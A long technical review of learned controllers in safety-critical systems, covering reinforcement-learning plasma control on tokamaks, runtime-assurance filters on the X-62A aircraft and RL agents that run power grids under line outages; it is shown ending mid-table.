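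In one discharge, the policy stayed in control, unchanged, while the plasma current ramped down. The falling current changed the system it was controlling, and the plasma drifted from the midplane with growing oscillations.

### A wider task with the same model

*State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that controls the plasma current and the position of the plasma's centre. The policy receives three error signals and sets six voltages once a millisecond, while a conventional PID loop still controls the fast vertical coils. A simple rigid-plasma model let the team train the policy in 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

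The researchers ran more than ten discharges. In the best-documented one, the policy kept control for 650 milliseconds. The average radial offset was 5 mm, compared with 16 mm in a similar discharge under PID. The average error in plasma current was almost the same, but the largest error was 32 kiloamperes under the policy and 19 under PID. One discharge for each controller is too few to rank them.

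That discharge had a limiter plasma, whose edge rests against a solid surface. The policy could not fully sustain stable control of divertor plasmas, in which an X-point directs escaping particles to a separate part of the vessel. The rigid model cannot represent an X-point or a change of shape, so more training in the same simulator would not have prepared the policy for divertor plasmas.

In the limiter result, the policy relied heavily on the coils that move the plasma sideways and reduced the current in those that mainly control its height. Guo and colleagues warn that this could reduce vertical stability in higher-performance plasmas, where displacements grow faster. The reward included the plasma's position but not its stability margin, so training did not reward the policy for preserving that margin.

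### Changed physics and false readings

*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) examined model error more systematically, but only in simulation. The simulated tokamak is about the size of ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France. Every half second, the policy adjusts the plasma current, beam power and elongation to control the plasma's stored energy and its safety factor, a measure of how tightly the magnetic field twists. The simulation prescribes the plasma's boundary, so it does not include the vertical instability.

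On the training model, the policy brought both quantities within 5% of their targets in 85 of 100 cases. In most of the others, the current and beam power had reached their upper limits. The team then changed the model's heat transport, density, conditions near the plasma's edge and fraction of beam power absorbed by the plasma. Without retraining, the policy's root-mean-square error was 5.3% on one altered version and 4.3% on another, compared with 3.2% on the original. These figures are only roughly comparable because each version had its own set of targets. The study did not test a conventional controller, so it does not show whether PID would have tolerated the same changes.

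Choi and colleagues also added a constant error to the stored-energy reading. The policy adjusted the heating until the reading returned close to its target of 270 megajoules. The true energy therefore settled at about 223 megajoules, 17% below the target, when the reading was 50 megajoules too high, and about 18% above the target when the reading was 50 megajoules too low. The team treat the correction as evidence that the policy uses feedback and has not just memorised settings. The same behaviour makes false sensor readings dangerous, as with the water tank's swapped sensor lines.

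Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem on DIII-D in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*. They learned a model of the plasma from about 16,000 past discharges and trained policies to control how temperature and rotation vary across it. A second network summarises the plasma's recent behaviour for the policy, much as Rapid Motor Adaptation does for a walking robot. Another network converts the clean data from past discharges into the noisier readings available during operation. In simulated tests with such readings, this conversion reduced the penalty for rotation errors by about 60%.

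Sonker and colleagues tested the policies in two real discharges, with no conventional controller for comparison. In the rotation test, the readings jumped soon after the policy took over, which the team attribute largely to measurement error. The policy cut the beam power in response and overshot. In the temperature test, the plasma was already heating quickly, and its temperature averaged about 40% above the target. The team add that sensors and actuators often drop out in real tests, but their training did not include such failures.

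### Missing sensors and failed coils

Sorokin and colleagues trained a policy to handle missing sensors. At the start of each simulated run, each of the 114 magnetic sensors had a 30% chance of being masked, meaning the policy received that sensor's average value instead of a real reading. The policy received no list of the masked sensors. The team then tested it in simulation without the 33 sensors that were actually out of use on DIII-D. The policy's average boundary error over 120 shapes was 4.1 cm, compared with 3.4 cm for a policy trained with exactly those 33 sensors missing.

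A policy trained with 10% of its sensors missing had an average boundary error of 5.4 cm. A policy trained with 50% missing had an average error of 3.9 cm, but it lost the X-point configuration for some shapes. An engineer who compared only average boundary error would have chosen this less reliable policy.

The 30% policy then controlled two DIII-D discharges with the same 33 sensors masked. The average boundary error was between 2.6 and 3.4 cm, and the plasma kept its intended type of shape. In one discharge, the X-point was 6.9 cm off target, compared with 2.8 cm in the independent simulator. The team suspect that the cause was a constant offset in the raw sensor readings. Engineers had calibrated rtEFIT to absorb such offsets, but the policy bypasses it.

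This is useful evidence about sensors that engineers know are missing, because the sensors were inspected before the discharge and the mask stayed the same throughout. A probe that fails partway through a discharge and keeps sending plausible but false values is a harder test. Sorokin and colleagues leave changes of mask during a discharge to future work.

None of these experiments tested the loss of a coil or its power supply. Such a fault changes what the policy's commands do. On DIII-D, even a planned change of this kind needs preparation, because each of Subbotin and colleagues' policies works with only one wiring arrangement of the coils and supplies. Losing a vertical control coil would also leave only milliseconds to respond.

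The tests include too few discharges to estimate how often learned control would end in a disruption. A controller that caused a disruption in 4% of discharges would still complete ten in a row without a disruption about two times out of three. In these tests, learned policies controlled real plasmas for up to a few seconds and tolerated some chosen changes in heating and sensors.

### Ending a discharge

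During the EXL-50U tests, the ordinary control system took over again at the end of each window. Guo and colleagues say their policy needs a fallback PID controller and an interlock, an automatic protection circuit, because training does not guarantee that the plasma and coils will stay within their limits. Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a future power plant could treat any condition outside a policy's training range as a failure and activate machine protection. This would require sensors that can detect the departure in time.

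A fallback must also correct the displacement that builds up before it takes over. At the illustrative growth rate of 500 per second, a delay of 5 milliseconds makes the displacement about twelve times as large. The fallback may then need more force than the coils can supply, even if it could easily have controlled the original displacement.

If the plasma is still under control, the preferred way to stop is to ramp down its current and heating gradually. Plasma conditions change during a ramp-down, and Xing and colleagues' policy lost accuracy during one. A policy that works only while the current is steady therefore needs another controller to stop the plasma safely. Sonker and colleagues cite separate work that used reinforcement learning to avoid disruptions during the ramp-down.

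Once a disruption is unavoidable, the protection system can inject impurities that radiate the plasma's heat away before it strikes the wall in a concentrated burst. This can limit the damage, but the discharge still ends in a disruption. *Radial electric field–driven transient enhancement of inward impurity pinch* (2026), a study of the Chinese tokamak EAST, notes that it remains difficult to get the impurities deep enough into the plasma and spread them evenly.

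## The X-62A aircraft: a learned pilot inside monitored limits

A tokamak's fallback controller may have only milliseconds to act, but one on an aircraft at high altitude usually has longer. This makes it practical to fly a learned controller without proving that it is safe, as long as something simpler can always take over. The US Air Force does this with the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter that carries experimental control software. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how teams in a DARPA programme uploaded machine-learning agents to the aircraft in early December 2022, and the agents flew it in simulated combat.

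A safety pilot on board can disconnect the agent at any time. An automatic system from the 1990s also monitors more than 200 limits, according to the trade publication The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve.

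Engineers changed the agents often. In the 2022 tests, they swapped one set of algorithms for another in minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The DARPA teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, as Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Reverifying a neural network after each change would have been impractical. The school did not change the safety trips, and Gray says they kept the risk of every test no higher than that of ordinary F-16 flying.

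### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the standard form of this arrangement with colleagues in the 1990s. Their Simplex architecture lets operators try new control software without endangering the physical system it controls. It pairs a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify with a lower-performing one that is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. A monitor reads the system's state many times a second, and a switch determines which controller's commands reach the actuators.

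At each step, the monitor predicts where the complex controller's next command would take the plant. The switch passes the command if the backup could still keep the plant within its limits from there, and otherwise selects the backup. Some designs return control to the complex controller as soon as the danger has passed, while others keep using the backup until the plant meets a stricter condition. The safety proof only has to cover the backup, the monitor and the switch, so it holds however badly the complex controller behaves. Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, and shutdown systems in chemical plants similarly separate safety functions from normal control.

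On the X-62A, the agent is the complex controller and the safety trips are the monitor. The backup is the F-16's ordinary flight controls and the safety pilot, whom nobody can verify the way they would verify software. Runtime assurance can also supervise human pilots. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a system for military jets that rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a collision with the ground.

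### A vehicle braking before a wall

The monitor needs to know the recoverable set, which is like the water tank's safe set except that only the backup's actions count. Suppose a learned controller drives a vehicle towards a wall, and the backup brakes at b = 8 m/s². From a speed v, the vehicle needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, or 25 m at 20 m/s. If the wall is d metres away, the spare distance is

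h = d − v²/(2b)

The vehicle is in the recoverable set as long as h is at least zero. The monitor also has to allow for the time between its checks. If it checks ten times a second, a vehicle at a steady 20 m/s travels 2 m in that time, so the backup has to start before the gap falls below 27 m.

Switching straight from normal driving to full braking is abrupt. A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. It is a function such as h that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge, and every command has to satisfy

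dh/dt + α · h ≥ 0

The constant α sets how quickly the vehicle may use up its spare distance. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly, but at the edge it must not fall at all. For this vehicle, the condition limits the acceleration to b · (αh/v − 1). The table gives this limit at 20 m/s with α = 1 per second.

| Distance to wall | Spare distance h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
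| 65 m | 40 m | 8 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² (half braking) |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 m/s² (full braking) |

A program called a safety filter applies the condition. If the learned controller's command is permitted, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest permitted command.

### A hazard analysis for a neural-network wingman

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) works out what such a filter would need on a real aircraft. It analyses a hypothetical test called Have Leash, in which a neural network flies the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside its permitted airspace, and the safety trips and a safety pilot provide further protection.

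Hobbs and colleagues used systems theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for dangerous interactions between working parts as well as broken components. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. Hobbs and colleagues listed five losses, from death or injury to a failed mission, and six hazards, including loss of separation and loss of control. The analysts then draw every controller, human or automatic, and every signal between them. For each signal, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller sends it in the wrong situation, fails to send it, sends it too early or too late, or sends it for the wrong length of time. They call each harmful case an "unsafe control action", then look for its possible causes and write requirements.

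| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Network sends a command that would bring the aircraft too close together | Training ignored safety limits | Penalise such commands in training, use a filter in training, or do both |
| Filter sends an unsafe command | The network has stopped sending commands | Use the network's last command in the calculation |
| Filter sends an unsafe command | A position report is false | Compare readings with their history and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot if they are implausible |
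| Filter sends its command too late | The calculation takes too long | Finish within part of the allotted time |
| Filter sends no command when one is needed | Someone switched it back on after the aircraft had already broken a limit | Check for this and warn the crew first |

Most of these failures could occur even if the network flew well. A filter with correct mathematics would still be dangerous if it sent a speed in feet per second to a component that expected knots, because the component would read the speed as 69% too high. Hobbs and colleagues also require the filter to work in every condition the safety trips allow. Otherwise the aircraft could reach a state where the filter no longer works but no trip has occurred. They let designers decide how often the filter may miss a danger or intervene unnecessarily.

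### Flying the filter against a human pilot

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a filter based on control barrier functions on the X-62A. To their knowledge, this was the first such test on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. No AI agent took part, and the filter supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits.

An aircraft's recoverable set is too complicated for a formula like the vehicle's. The filter instead keeps simulating its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present state. If the simulated aircraft completes the turn within all the limits, the present state is recoverable, and the smallest margin in that simulation serves as h. The filter then blends the two commands:

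u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

Far from a limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has control. At the edge of the recoverable set, λ reaches 1 and the backup takes over completely. The constant β sets how early the blending begins.

Over five flights and 14 test points, the aircraft stayed out of the forbidden airspace and between a floor of 18,700 feet (5,700 m) and a ceiling of 22,700 feet (6,900 m). The load on the pilot exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The filter kept the command within the limit, but the aircraft overshot the command, which the filter's simplified model did not predict. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. Giving the backup more authority would reduce this motion but leave the pilot with less control. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the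 filter's limits covered.

The pilot's attacks make this a demanding test of the filter on a healthy aircraft. The tests did not include damage or false sensor readings, and 14 test points are too few to reveal rare failures.

### Differences between simulation and flight

The learned agents flew 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022. DARPA's programme manager said the teams met no major issues but found some differences from the simulations, according to The Aviationist's *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA* (2023). In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the companies involved, gives an example from its early test flights. Test pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, so engineers added the pilots' rule of thumb for approach speed to its training, and later flights improved. Shield AI expected its agents to win more than 90%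 of offensive matches before they flew, but that win rate does not measure how safely a person can fly nearby.

In September 2023, agents flew the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (600 m) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, presumably their combined closing speed. Shield AI lists a minimum separation of 1,000 feet as one criterion for stopping a test. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at that speed would cover the last 1,000 feet in less than 0.6 seconds. A monitor therefore has to account for closing speed as well as distance, as with the vehicle and the wall.

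Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during these dogfights, which is encouraging but does not rule out automatic trips or interventions on other flights. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* notes that the two aircraft exchanged data throughout, which gave the agent unusually good information. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by an Air Force test pilot, lists real sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things X-62A tests had left out.

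The Air Force partly closed the sensor gap in April 2026. In a project called Have Heat, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). These intercepts do not show how the agent would respond if it lost its target or tracked a false one. A parallel project, Have Holidays, tested updated safety constraints meant to keep an agent within its operators' limits.

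### Agents that come to depend on the monitor

Engineers can also use a monitor in training, so that the agent explores without crashing, but the agent may then never learn to avoid the dangers that the monitor prevents. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) compared several monitors and learning algorithms and concluded that training with runtime assurance always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on the monitor. Switching monitors of the Simplex type, with an explicitly defined safe set, helped learning most.

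*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) describes a simulation with three moving agents and four obstacles. A policy trained with a filter, using the SAC algorithm, collided in 98.3% of episodes once the researchers removed the filter. A filter can replace many different unsafe commands with the same safe one, so the learning algorithm gets no signal that the original commands were bad. A policy trained with a second algorithm, which kept it closer to recorded actions, collided in 8.0% of episodes.

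The researchers then trained the policies to imitate filtered commands as well as to earn reward. This eliminated collisions in the original setting. When they increased the number of agents to 16 without retraining, agents collided in 2% to 13% of episodes, compared with every episode when the policies were trained without imitation.

Dependence on the filter may seem harmless if the filter always stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and operation so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. A monitor can also improve control. In *Learning When to Act*, removing the monitor and its penalty roughly doubled one measure of deviation on the simulated cart-pole and tripled it on the quadrotor.

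However, two layers of protection are less effective if the agent relies on the monitor to correct it. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent sends a dangerous command in one flight in 1,000, and the monitor fails in one flight in 1,000. If these events are independent, they coincide about once in a million flights. But an agent that needs correction on every flight is in danger whenever the monitor fails, which is once in 1,000 flights. The agent's behaviour without the monitor therefore still matters. The plan for Have Leash included networks trained with and without the filter, which would allow this comparison in flight.

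### False readings, hidden faults and false alarms

In the design that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, the network, the filter and the safety trips all receive the same position report, so one false reading can cause errors in all three, much as corrupted instruments misled the pilot of the X-15-3. If the braking vehicle's sensor overstates the distance by 5 m, a monitor that switches at a reading of 25 m starts to brake 20 m from the wall, and the vehicle hits it at about 9 m/s.

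Engineers usually guard against faulty sensor readings by adding duplicate sensors and plausibility checks, which catch a sudden impossible jump more easily than a slow drift. Hobbs and colleagues also rely on the safety pilot, who can compare the instruments with the view outside, which does not pass through the aircraft's sensors.

A fault in the plant can shrink the recoverable set while the monitor's model stays the same. If the vehicle's brakes lose a quarter of their force, it needs 33 m to stop from 20 m/s. A monitor with the old model still doesn't trigger braking until the vehicle is 25 m from the wall, so the vehicle hits it at 10 m/s. Similarly, a damaged control surface could make an aircraft's backup turn wider than the filter's simulation predicts. The proof would then no longer apply, because it assumes an undamaged aircraft.

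A runtime assurance monitor's model does not have to be exact. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), researchers built a filter on a very simple model of flight and tested it in a detailed simulation of the X-62A based on flight data. The filter kept the aircraft safe while a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew it. This is evidence that the filter tolerated ordinary model mismatch, but damage to an aircraft can make the mismatch far larger.

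Designers can also hold some capability in reserve. The safety trips confine the X-62A to a smaller range of conditions than an F-16 can handle, which leaves the pilot room to recover even if the aircraft responds somewhat worse than expected. A monitor could also look for signs that the model is wrong. In the Have Remy flights, which Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026, students at the Test Pilot School tested missile-evasion agents at more than 100 test points. The Aviationist reports that they also gave feedback on algorithms that compare an agent's performance in flight and in simulation. A persistent difference could warn of a fault before the aircraft reaches a limit, although the monitor would still need to determine how much the recoverable set had shrunk.

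Each allowance for faults makes false alarms more common. If the designer assumes braking of 6 m/s² and the brakes achieve 8, the monitor intervenes about 8 m too early on every approach at 20 m/s. Singletary and colleagues saw a similar effect in flight, where their filter became active relatively far from the altitude floor. To reduce it, they suggest a better backup manoeuvre or finer tuning of the blend.

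Training with the filter can recover some of the lost performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and operated with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to satisfy the safety constraints. The proof compares policies under the same constraints, so it does not show that training can recover performance lost to an overcautious constraint. A neural network filter may estimate danger more precisely. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), such a filter let a strong policy control a robot arm without unnecessary overrides. But a learned filter is much harder to verify than the simple components that Sha's argument depends on.

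The Air Force wants to use this work in combat drones and, according to TWZ, hopes to field the first by 2030. In the Have Leash analysis, the safety pilot checks the sensors, watches for the lead aircraft's jet wash (which the filter does not model), and takes over if the filter fails. The drones will have no safety pilot on board, so automatic systems or a remote operator would have to do all three.

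## Power grid agents that face sudden line failures

Most automatic protection on a power grid covers one piece of equipment at a time, unlike the X-62A's monitor, which protects the whole aircraft. A transmission line that carries too much current overheats, so a protective device disconnects it. The power then shifts to other lines, which may overload and be disconnected too. Such a cascade can black out a region even if every protective device works correctly.

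Grid operators guard against cascading failures with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep operating normally after losing any single element, such as a line or a power plant. In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020), Omnes, Marot and Donnot of the French grid operator RTE credit the industry's success to this rule. They warn that grids now run closer to their limits and that operators do not have time to simulate every possible failure as often as they need to. A learned agent could do most of this simulation during training and then respond quickly.

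### Losing one of three lines

Suppose three parallel lines carry 300 MW from distant power stations to a city. Power divides among them according to their impedance (opposition to current), regardless of how much each line can safely carry. Lines A and B have the same impedance and line C has twice as much, so A and B each carry 40% of the power and C carries 20%.

| Line | Limit | All lines working | After A fails | After operators split the substation |
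|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 MW | 120 MW | – | – |
| B | 160 MW | 120 MW | 200 MW | 155 MW |
| C | 150 MW | 60 MW | 100 MW | 145 MW |

When line A fails, line B carries 25% more than its limit. If nobody acts, B disconnects, line C has to carry all 300 MW, and the city loses power. The limits of the three lines add up to 470 MW, but the grid meets the N-1 rule only when the city draws 240 MW or less. At 240 MW, losing A leaves B carrying exactly its limit of 160 MW.

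At 300 MW, operators can still keep the city supplied with power if they act before B disconnects. They can raise output by 60 MW at a power station in the city and lower it by the same amount at the distant ones. This is called redispatch, and it costs money. They can also split the city's substation into two halves, so that B supplies customers who use 155 MW and C supplies the rest. Switching is cheap, but each half then depends on a single line.

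### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

RTE and its partners created the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, held from 2019 to 2023, to test how well software agents could operate simulated power grids. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which attracted more than 300 participants. The grid in its robustness track had 36 substations and 59 lines.

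Each test run covered one week in steps of five minutes. At every step, the agent received the complete state of the grid, including the flow on each line and the production and consumption at each substation. It could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and change the output of power stations. It could simulate an action before taking it, but it was not told what future demand would be or which line would fail next. A line that stayed overloaded for too long disconnected automatically, and the run ended as soon as any substation could no longer supply its customers.

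An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that never acted, and 80 for keeping the grid running all week. It could earn up to 20 more points by reducing operating costs. The final score was the average over 24 weeks.

### An opponent that disconnects lines

In the robustness track, a program called the opponent disconnected one line for four hours in every 24-hour period, at a random time. Omnes and colleagues let it choose among ten lines with probability

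P(line i) ∝ ρᵢ / αᵢ

Here ρᵢ is the current on line i as a fraction of the line's limit, and αᵢ is the average of that fraction over time. The opponent was therefore more likely to pick heavily loaded lines, but dividing by αᵢ kept it from always picking the same busy ones. If two lines were both at 80% of their limits, but one averaged 40% and the other 80%, the line that averaged 40% was twice as likely to fail.

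Worst-case training would require an opponent that always picks the most harmful outage. The organisers had to finalise their opponent before the competition, and they had no reliable and varied agents to train it against.

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) gives three principles for the opponent's design. The first is limited aggressiveness. The opponent cut only one line at a time, because too many outages would make the competition unlike real grid operation and discourage participants. The second is unpredictability, so that agents could not learn the pattern of outages. For the 2021 edition, the organisers set outages at random intervals, about one a day on average, each lasting between two and eight hours. The third is fairness. All participants faced outages at the same times and of the same length, but not necessarily on the same lines,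 because the choice of line depended on how heavily each agent had loaded them.

These principles make the competition fair and solvable, but they also limit what a good score can show. The opponent cut only ten of the 59 lines, one at a time, and never attacked a power station. Those ten lines also went out of service for scheduled maintenance, so agents had practised running the grid without them.

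### Results of the 2020 robustness track

A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won with 59.26 points, ahead of Huawei with 46.89. The organisers' baseline, an expert system, scored about 25. Baidu's neural network proposed actions, and the agent checked the best ones in the simulator before choosing one. The rest of the top ten also used the simulator. Every agent failed to complete the same nine of the 24 weeks, almost all of them in winter, when demand was highest.

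In one December week, the opponent cut a very high-voltage line at 6 a.m. Baidu's agent kept the grid running with 20 actions over the next four hours, including combinations that the organisers considered beyond human operators. It then failed after another outage that they thought a human could most probably have handled. Yet in the same analysis, they list this week as nearly impossible without voltage control or the option to disconnect some customers. The organisers evidently found it hard to tell which failures a better agent could have avoided.

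Omnes and colleagues ran several agents again, with and without the opponent.

| Agent | Trained with the opponent | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, first place | Yes | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Huawei, second place | Yes | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| Third place | Yes | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| Agent from an earlier competition | No | 58.2 | 19.1 |

The third-placed agent scored highest when the opponent was absent but lost almost 29 points when it was present. The agent that had trained without the opponent lost 39 points. This suggests that training with outages helps, but only one strong agent had trained without them, so Omnes and colleagues could not be sure.

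They also measured how well each agent prepared for failures. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked whether any other line would overload, before the agent could respond. Baidu's agent was clearly the best prepared. The second- and third-placed agents were hardly better than a simple baseline, so they probably relied on correcting overloads afterwards. A grid under such an agent, like the city with 300 MW of demand, may break the N-1 rule and depend on a quick and correct response.

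### A trained adversary against the winning agents

Random outages may miss the lines and moments that would do the most harm. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, therefore trained an adversary to find them, much like the one that toppled ANYmal. Every 50 steps, or roughly every four hours, it could disconnect one line from a set of about a sixth of the grid's lines. The researchers excluded from this set any line whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

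The tests used Baidu's agent and one from the Korean university KAIST that had won an earlier competition in 2020, which did not include an opponent. The longest possible run was 864 steps, or three days. The rewards for the two agents are on different scales.

| Outages | Baidu: reward (thousands) | Baidu: steps survived | KAIST: score | KAIST: steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 772.9 | 864 | 41.2 | 738 |
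| Random | 94.7 | 104 | −67.6 | 55 |
| Weighted by load | 139.9 | 155 | −69.7 | 44 |
| Trained adversary | 6.0 | 7 | −80.8 | 35 |

Much of the damage came from outages being more frequent than in the competition, where the opponent attacked only once a day. Random outages alone cut the survival time of Baidu's agent from three days to less than nine hours. The trained adversary did only slightly more harm to KAIST's agent than random outages did, but it caused a blackout under Baidu's agent after about 35 minutes. In most runs a single outage was enough, a failure the N-1 rule is meant to prevent.

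An agent's score without attacks also poorly predicted its score under attack. In a run without outages, KAIST's agent scored 47.9 and the agent that had placed third in the same competition scored 2.7. Against an adversary trained on a different, weaker agent, KAIST's agent scored −23.1 and the third-placed agent scored −6.8, although KAIST's survived slightly longer.

Pan and colleagues then retrained KAIST's agent with each kind of outage. The table shows how many of the 864 steps it survived.

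| Outages in the test | No outages in training | Trained with random outages | Trained with load-weighted outages | Trained with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 746 | 776 | 864 |
| Random | 65 | 102 | 91 | 308 |
| Weighted by load | 44 | 141 | 108 | 419 |
| Trained adversary | 46 | 24 | 39 | 333 |

Training with the adversary extended the agent's survival under attack from about four hours to 28, and the agent stopped having blackouts on a grid without outages. Its score against the adversary rose from −76.5 to −39.0, still well below the zero that an agent scores by doing nothing on a grid without outages. Training with random outages gave no protection against the adversary.

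Pan and colleagues kept the adversary fixed during retraining and tested the retrained agent against the same kind of learned attack. A new adversary might find other weak points, as happened with the retrained walking robot. The researchers leave repeated rounds of attack and retraining to future work.

### Agents that warn the operator

For the 2021 competition, the organisers assumed that human operators would remain in charge. Agents had to raise an alarm when they predicted that they would fail, and say which of three areas of the grid was in danger. Because operators can attend to only a limited number of alarms, each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which grew by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three.

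If the grid failed, the organisers scored the warning as

S = 100 · (1 − |35 − τ| / 25) · F

Here τ is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure, and F is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before the failure, which would give the operator time to study the problem. Alarms less than ten minutes or more than an hour before the failure did not count. An agent earned 100 points for a week without a failure and lost 200 for a failure without a valid alarm. The alarm score made up 30% of the total.

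The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of eight. In six of the other seven failures, the alarm came only ten minutes before the blackout, often just after the opponent had cut a high-voltage line. The listed scores fit a version of the scoring formula that squares the timing fraction. If that version was used, eight of the nine valid warnings named the wrong area.

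The organisers then tested two simple alarm rules in 24 month-long runs, all of which ended in failure. The first rule raised an alarm if one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 runs with an agent that never acted and in 10 with a capable expert system. The second rule also simulated the loss of each line that could be attacked in advance of any attack, which raised the totals to 21 and 13 respectively.

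The expert system was harder to predict because it resolved many overloads by itself. The alarms for those overloads used up the attention budget, and the remaining failures had more complicated causes. It can therefore be harder to tell when a person should take over from a more capable controller.

### A 2026 agent on a small grid

Newer agents plan further ahead. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted the approach of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. When a line reaches 98% of its limit, their agent simulates many sequences of switching actions and looks for one that keeps the grid running. They tested it in four-week runs on the 14-substation grid from the first competition.

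The best version survived 98.43% of the available time on average, compared with 91.80% for a strong agent without this kind of search and 10.5% for one that never acted. The 98.43% figure averages the highest results from four training runs, so it is somewhat optimistic. The agent nearly solves the benchmark under ordinary changes in supply and demand, but the paper's main text doesn't describe an opponent that cuts lines, so the figure is not comparable with the robustness results.

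The most successful reward gave one point for each step the grid survived. In separate tests, agents learned fastest when they received only the line loads. Searching without learned guidance worked almost as well as the original guided method and needed less training. Zetto and colleagues suggest that search and knowledge of physics may matter more here than the learned policy. The search still depends on a simulator that correctly predicts how the grid will respond.

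### Two real blackouts

Cascades of overloaded lines still cause real blackouts. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, describes a blackout that began when a broken wire disconnected a 400 kV line. A few minutes later, generation in one area fell unexpectedly, and other lines became overloaded. A second line then disconnected, the area separated from the rest of the grid, and its supply collapsed. The competitions represent most of this sequence, but their opponent never removes generation.

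Zetto and colleagues also cite the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 when they introduce the dangers of overloaded lines. The official investigation report, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), instead attributes the blackout to excessive voltage. It describes the blackout as the first with this cause and Europe's most severe in over 20 years.

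Voltage depends strongly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power.

In the half hour before the collapse, operators twice damped oscillations in the grid by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. From 12:32, several large renewable plants reduced their output. These plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less when the grid needed them to absorb more.

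At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, which cut off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed by 928 MW across several provinces. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage further. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, but some generators only had to stay connected up to that same voltage, so they had no margin. Operators still had shunt reactors in reserve but had to connect them by hand and ran out of time. By 12:33:24 the peninsula had lost its last link to France.

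Automatic systems disconnected customers as designed, but these systems respond to a shortage of generation and could not stop the voltage from rising. The grid met the N-1 rule in all the operators' calculations that morning, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, says that no short circuit or switching operation started the blackout and that its combined causes went beyond what the N-1 rule covers. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but ENTSO-E's panel also found several interacting causes.

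The 2020 and 2021 competitions could represent only part of this event.

| What happened in Spain | How the competitions treat it |
|---|---|
| Changes in exports and reconnected lines altered the flows | Included, and agents can reconnect lines and redispatch generation |
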